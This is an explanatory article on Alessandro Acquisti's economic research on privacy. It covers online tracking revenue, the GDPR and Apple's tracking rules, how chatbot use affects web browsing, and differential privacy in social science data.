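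Even the link between concern and disclosure is unsettled. Masur and Ranzini closely replicated three well-known studies of sharing on social networks, including one that Acquisti cites as an example of attitudes matching behavior. About two-thirds of the original effects were significant and in the same direction. But the replication found a positive link between concern and disclosure instead of a negative one, meaning that people who worried more also shared more.

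In 2023, Jessica Colnago, Lorrie Faith Cranor and Acquisti looked for people who say privacy matters little but protect it anyway. They showed 255 people in the United States a random selection of privacy-protecting behaviors and asked which ones they had done. The vast majority reported most of the behaviors they saw, and so did a majority of those who had said privacy was not particularly important to them. The answers were self-reports, and people may have other reasons for habits that protect privacy. Someone might keep separate email accounts for work and home just to stay organized. The study therefore shows that these habits are common, but it is weaker evidence that people adopt them to protect their privacy.

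### What economists measure

In his essay on the state of the field, Acquisti made this argument to his fellow economists. He relied on the psychologist Irwin Altman, who in the 1970s described privacy as the continual adjustment of boundaries between oneself and others. Telling a friend a secret and keeping it from everyone else are both part of this process. By this definition, widespread sharing on social media does not show that people have stopped wanting privacy. Acquisti admitted that he had appreciated Altman's importance for economics only after his doctorate, and that Posner's narrower definition had influenced his own research too.

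One piece of Acquisti's evidence for a strong demand for privacy is weaker than he suggests. He cites the finding that half of the participants who started with an anonymous $10 card would not exchange it for a trackable $12 one, but does not mention in that passage that nine in ten of those who started with the trackable card kept it. The argument of his 2013 paper implies that neither figure measures demand by itself.

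Acquisti's main criticism is that economists have mostly measured the costs of privacy protection, such as how much rules reduce the effectiveness of advertisements or slow the adoption of medical records. He considers many of these studies rigorous, but thinks that together they give an incomplete picture. Costs to businesses appear quickly in company data, while the benefits of protection may take years to emerge and be hard to trace to a rule. Researchers who need publishable results therefore have good reason to study the costs. A study's framing can also emphasize the costs even when it finds a benefit. "Privacy Regulation and Barriers to Public Health" found that privacy protection could increase demand for COVID-19 vaccines.

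The harms are so varied that they are hard to add up, which Acquisti calls the aggregation problem. Some are tiny but constant, such as the time trackers add to loading a web page. Blocking them can make a page load almost a quarter of a second faster, so a person who visits 100 pages a day might lose about two and a half hours a year. In a rare and severe case, Mississippi prosecutors used a woman's search history to support a murder charge after her pregnancy failed, and she spent time in jail before the case was dismissed.

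An invented example shows how such harms can escape notice. Suppose data collection exposes each person to 200 harms a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and a cost of $1,000 if it does. Studied alone, each harm would have an expected cost of 10 cents per person, which hardly seems worth regulating. Together they would cost $20 per person, or $5 billion a year for 250 million people. Real harms are harder to add up because nobody has a full list of them or their probabilities, new uses of old data keep appearing, and some harms, such as humiliation or lost autonomy, have no obvious price.

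Acquisti also argues against relying on notice and consent because people cannot weigh harms that even researchers cannot list. Privacy policies take too long to read and are often ambiguous, and people who read them tend to interpret them to fit their expectations. Better design does not fully solve the problem either. In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) warned that simple framing or misdirection could cancel the effect of even a clear notice. Acquisti objects that the system makes consumers responsible for managing a problem they did not create and cannot control.

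Information can still help in the right conditions. In a 2011 experiment by Janice Tsai, Serge Egelman, Cranor and Acquisti, a shopping search engine displayed compact privacy ratings beside its results, and some people paid more to buy from sites with better protection. A European field study later replicated the result. Comparing a few sellers with the relevant facts at hand is much easier than trying to foresee every future use of one's data.

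Economists have serious arguments for the narrower approach. Posner argued in 1981 that to describe freedom and autonomy as privacy "is simply to relabel an old subject". A definition that covers so much gives an economist little to test. Abraham Wickelgren wrote in 2015 that critics of data collection rarely explain what market failure would prevent companies from offering the right amount of privacy. Ginger Jin and Andrew Stivers proposed in 2017 that regulators should first establish that a market failure exists and is likely to cause net harm, and then choose a remedy. Without such a test, someone could justify almost any rule by appealing to harms that nobody has measured. Acquisti himself concedes that studies may report mainly costs because there are mainly costs to find.

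He replies that regulators cannot apply a net-harm test fairly when researchers have measured only one side. He would shift the burden of proof to companies and economists, asking them for evidence that existing services could not work with less personal data. That would correct the imbalance he describes but could create another, because a useful product that was never built because of a privacy rule is also hard to observe.

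## Advertising, regulation, AI and the move to MIT

By the late 2010s Acquisti was working less on how people make privacy choices and more on who profits from the data they give up. Much of this work concerned behavioral advertising, which is chosen for each viewer using records of their past activity. The industry argued that such advertising pays for free content, so limits on tracking would leave people with less to read. Federal Trade Commission staff made a similar prediction in 2018, according to the trade publication MediaPost.

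### What a tracking cookie earns a publisher

Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti tested part of this argument in *Online Tracking and Publishers’ Revenues* (2019), using records of millions of ads that a large media company sold on its 60 websites during one week in May 2016. They studied the ads sold in open auctions, which made up more than 90% of the total. In about 91% of these sales, the visitor had a tracking cookie, which let the auction house look up her interests. Without a cookie, advertisers could still take account of the page, her device and her location.

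In theory, a cookie could raise or lower the publisher's revenue, because the winner of such an auction usually pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three advertisers would each bid 2 cents for an unknown visitor, and a cookie reveals that she is shopping for a car. If one advertiser sells cars, it might raise its bid to 6 cents while the others drop to 1, and the price falls from 2 cents to 1. If two sell cars and both bid 6 cents, the price rises to 6.

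Ads with a cookie sold for an average of $1.18 per thousand, and ads without one for $0.74. But visitors with cookies also differed in other ways, such as their browser: 97% of ads in Chrome had a cookie, compared with 84% in Safari. The researchers therefore estimated the probability p that each visitor would have a cookie, given her device, location and other details. They weighted each ad with a cookie by 1/p and each ad without one by 1/(1 − p). If browsers were the only difference, an ad without a cookie would count about 33 times in Chrome and 6 times in Safari, so the few Chrome visits without cookies would represent Chrome users as a whole. The researchers combined these weights with a model of revenue, so that their estimate would hold if either the cookie model or the revenue model was right.

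They concluded that a cookie raised the publisher's revenue by about 4%, or $0.00008 per ad. These two figures come from different versions of the calculation. The estimated averages in dollars, $0.93 and $1.02 per thousand ads, differ by about 9%. The 4% comes from a version in logarithms, which gives less weight to a few expensive ads. Both percentages are far below the raw gap of 59%.

Google replied that most earlier studies had found much larger losses, including 52% less revenue from users who opted out of behavioral advertising. It acknowledged that such studies must account for every relevant difference between users, a caution that also applies to the 4% estimate. Experiments avoid that problem. *Privacy Interventions and Publishers’ Revenues* (Kircher, Grossman and colleagues, 2026), which Acquisti co-wrote, reports that experiments run by industry found price differences of 21%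 to 70%. The IAB, a trade body, likewise argued in *The Socio Economic Impact of Internet Tracking* (2020) that publishers lose revenue when they lose tracking data.

Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers counted what advertisers paid or what publishers received. Advertisers pay intermediaries for services that rely on cookies, so without cookies the price an advertiser pays can fall further than the sum a publisher receives. The Wall Street Journal's *Behavioral Ad Targeting Not Paying Off for Publishers, Study Suggests* cited an estimate that intermediaries take 60 cents of every dollar spent on automated advertising. Acquisti told the newspaper it was hard to know whether their fees matched the value they added. The 4% estimate comes from one company in one week, when advertisers could still track most visitors, so it does not show what would happen if they could track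 nobody.

In online experiments with Eduardo Schnadower Mustri and Idris Adjerid, Acquisti also found that targeted ads led people to more expensive products and lower-quality vendors than they could find by searching. Paying more does not always leave shoppers worse off, since an ad may show them something they would not have looked for.

### Google's advisory council

On March 26, 2019, Google named Acquisti to an eight-member council to advise it on AI. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) said the group would meet four times that year and consider questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

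On March 30, Acquisti declined a seat on Google's AI ethics council. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) quotes his tweet, in which he said he was devoted to research on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI but did not believe the council was "the right forum for me" to do that work. He gave no other reason and declined to comment further, according to Fortune (2019).

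By April 1, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter protesting the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. Acquisti's tweet did not mention her. Google ended the council on April 4, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment".

### Privacy rules, publishers and apps

Acquisti and his co-authors next compared the industry's forecasts with what happened after two large privacy changes. The first was the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Deloitte had warned in a 2013 report that it could eliminate 2.8 million jobs. The second was App Tracking Transparency, which Apple introduced in April 2021 and which requires apps to ask users before tracking them across other companies' apps and sites. Facebook predicted that the change would force developers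 of free apps to start charging.

Both studies used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a group that the rule affected less or not at all:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

Suppose European news sites published 100 articles a week before the GDPR and 104 after it, while American sites went from 100 to 110. European output rose, but the estimated effect of the GDPR is −6 articles a week, because European sites would have reached 110 if they had grown as much as the American ones. The estimate is wrong if the two groups were already following different trends, or if the GDPR also affected the American sites.

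Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues compared news and media websites in the European Union and the United States in *Does privacy regulation harm content providers?*, whose 2022 draft covered 909 sites. They found no evidence that European sites published less, lost quality or closed more often, although page views per user fell slightly. The data end in November 2019, so they would miss damage that took more than 18 months to appear. American sites with European visitors also had to follow the EU privacy law, which makes the comparison less clear.

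The 2022 draft suggests another reason the law did so little harm. The sites that cut tracking most sharply had few European visitors and little to lose. Sites that depended on European visitors either made no measurable change or seem to have rebuilt their data collection some months later. Even so, European sites' tracking settled below its earlier level, according to *How EU’s data protection regulation affected news and media websites* (2025), a press release on the study.

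Apple's rule was harder to avoid because the company's software enforced it. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (2026), Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, including Acquisti, cite reports that 75% to 95% of users did not agree to tracking. They compared Apple's App Store with Google Play over the 18 months around the change. The table converts their main estimates into approximate changes.

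| Outcome on Apple's store, relative to Google Play | Change |
|---|---|
| New apps entering | down 16% on average, with a sharp drop and then a recovery |
| Apps leaving | up 7% |
| Chance that an app is updated in a given month | down 0.7 percentage points (average 6.8%) |
| Advertising toolkits per app | down 0.09 (average 1.09) |
| Payment toolkits per app | up 0.01 (average 0.54) |

Existing apps received fewer new ratings, a rough sign of demand, while apps launched after the change did slightly better in their first month than earlier apps had in theirs. Cheyre and colleagues concluded in June 2026 that developers had adjusted instead of leaving.

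The researchers judged the size of most effects by Cohen's d, which divides an effect by the overall spread of the outcome, and treated anything below 0.3 as trivial. The drop in entry was above that threshold, at 0.38, and the rise in exits was just below it, at 0.299. The drop in updates had a d of only 0.036, yet it amounted to about a tenth of the average update rate. The recovery in new apps is therefore better evidence of resilience than the "trivial" label. The researchers did not observe profits, so some developers may have stayed in the market while earning less.

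Other researchers found larger and longer-lasting harms. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google Play and halved the entry of new ones. Critics at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study had no control condition and probably overestimated the exits. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported on a 2025 study that found lasting harm to European technology investment. Deisenroth and colleagues found that after Apple's change, the number of firms fell and prices rose in more affected offline industries relative to less affected ones. But Bian and colleagues found that financial fraud fell in regions with more iPhones.

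These findings can be compatible, because established news sites may continue publishing while investors avoid start-ups, and apps may survive while the businesses that advertise in them suffer. Kircher and colleagues offer a further explanation from their study of Apple's block on third-party cookies in every iPhone browser, which took effect in September 2020. They compared ad prices on iPhones and Android phones, using a sample of 100,000 ads a month. The average site earned 1.2% less per iPhone ad after the block. Larger sites lost more, but the gap between iPhones and Android phones had closed by about June 2021. Ads on desktop computers, where advertisers could still track many of the same people, earned 3.7% more for a time.

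Publishers' prices apparently recovered because the industry found other ways to track people. Kircher and colleagues argue that privacy rules have lasting economic costs when the industry cannot do this and the rules protect all users. For example, when YouTube stopped targeted advertising on videos for children, creators made fewer of them. The argument implies that some privacy rules do little economic harm because they give people little protection.

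Acquisti addressed the policy question in "Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads", a 2026 article with Pegah Moradi and Cristobal Cheyre. His MIT Sloan biography lists it in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*. Kircher and colleagues credit Moradi and Acquisti with the view that privacy measures have local effects. An advertiser that pays less to reach protected users may spend the savings on reaching others, so lower prices for one group need not reduce publishers' total revenue.

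### MIT and the Internet Behavior Experiment

Acquisti joined MIT Sloan in July 2025 as the T. Wilson (1953) Professor in Management and a professor of information technology. He also leads a new research group on data, markets and privacy at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy.

In an interview for *Research Group Probes the Challenges of Digital Privacy* (Krass, 2025), Acquisti described large language models as the main privacy issue of the moment. He saw some truth in the idea that free services such as Google searches and ChatGPT compensate people for their data. But he said "we don't fully understand" whether the compensation is fair, given that the data fuel both the services and the companies behind them. He presented this as a question for research.

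The Internet Behavior Experiment, which began in May 2025, may help answer part of that question. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Data, Markets and Privacy* lists collaborators at Cornell, Michigan, George Washington and Carnegie Mellon. Participants can earn up to $245 for installing software that records the pages they visit and keeping it for three months. The researchers randomly assign them to browse as usual, with protection from tracking, or with ads blocked. They plan to recruit 1,200 people.

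Random assignment removes the main weakness of the 2019 cookie study, in which people with and without cookies might have differed in ways the researchers could not see. However, the experiment includes only adults who use Chrome on Windows, have recently shopped online and do not already block ads, so it excludes many of the people who dislike advertising most.

### Language models and web traffic

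Search engines send people to other websites, many of which depend on that traffic, but a chatbot can answer a question without sending the user to another site. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), a February draft that Acquisti co-wrote, examined what happens to people's browsing when they start using a chatbot. It combined data from the first 308 participants in the Internet Behavior Experiment with 2019 to 2024 browsing records from Comscore, an audience measurement company. It did not use the experiment's random assignment.

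In the Comscore data, 4,394 people started using language models between August 2023 and January 2024. Afterward they visited a wider range of websites each week. They also searched more for a short time, but the later estimates were too imprecise to show whether searching then declined. The researchers warn that cause and effect may run the other way. Someone planning a house move, for instance, may try a chatbot and visit more websites because of the move. The chatbots these people adopted were also much weaker than those available in late 2026.

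Nicolas Padilla and co-authors also used Comscore data but found that people searched less and visited fewer small sites after adopting language models. Gholami and colleagues took their definition of adoption, three consecutive weeks of use, from that study. The two teams' findings on website visits can both be true, because people can visit more websites in total while small sites lose visitors. The later estimates of searching in *Beyond Search* are too imprecise to rule out the decline that Padilla's team found.

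The draft also measured whether chatbots direct people to a narrower set of sites. It used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of each site's squared share of visits. The index is 1 if all visits go to one site and 0.25 if they are split equally among four.

| Source of the visits | Within five minutes | Over the whole session |
|---|---|---|
| Search, by people who do not use language models | 0.674 | 0.654 |
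| Search, by people who use them | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| Language models | 0.639 | 0.634 |

The draft's introduction describes traffic from language models as systematically less concentrated than search traffic, but its abstract describes it only as no more concentrated. The figures support the abstract. When the same people used both tools, the differences were tiny, and over the whole session the concentration index was slightly higher for language models. Traffic from language models was more dispersed over both periods when measured by Shannon entropy, but the draft gives no margins of error for either measure.

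Later evidence suggests that the answer differs between individual households and the web as a whole. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (July 2026) found that ChatGPT's referrals were less concentrated than Google's overall, but more concentrated within households that had at least five referrals a week from each service. Both can be true if each household keeps returning to a few sites but different households favor different ones.

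### Research findings under differential privacy

In his most recent major study, Acquisti examines whether researchers must choose between privacy and reliable statistics. In MIT Sloan's *Data or privacy?*, he described the conventional view as a choice between a world with more data and one with more privacy, with "almost antithetical outcomes". Differential privacy is a direct test of that view. The method adds calibrated random noise to published statistics to limit what they reveal about any one person. The US debate is about whether government statistical agencies should continue to use it.

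A number called ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one person's record may change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about whether the person was in the data. A common way to protect a count is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 here. An error of 10 hardly matters in a count of 10,000 unemployed people in a city, but it makes a count of five in a village useless.

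In a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ryan Steed, Schnadower Mustri and Acquisti tested how adding noise to data to protect privacy affected 303 findings from 93 published studies. According to MIT Sloan's *New research finds privacy protections preserve most social science findings*, about 91% of the conclusions stayed the same under commonly used settings, and 77% under much stronger protection. The distortions were generally smaller than the variation seen in many replication studies. The 91% figure offers limited reassurance to someone studying a small population, such as a village or people with a rare disease, because the same amount of noise distorts those results more.
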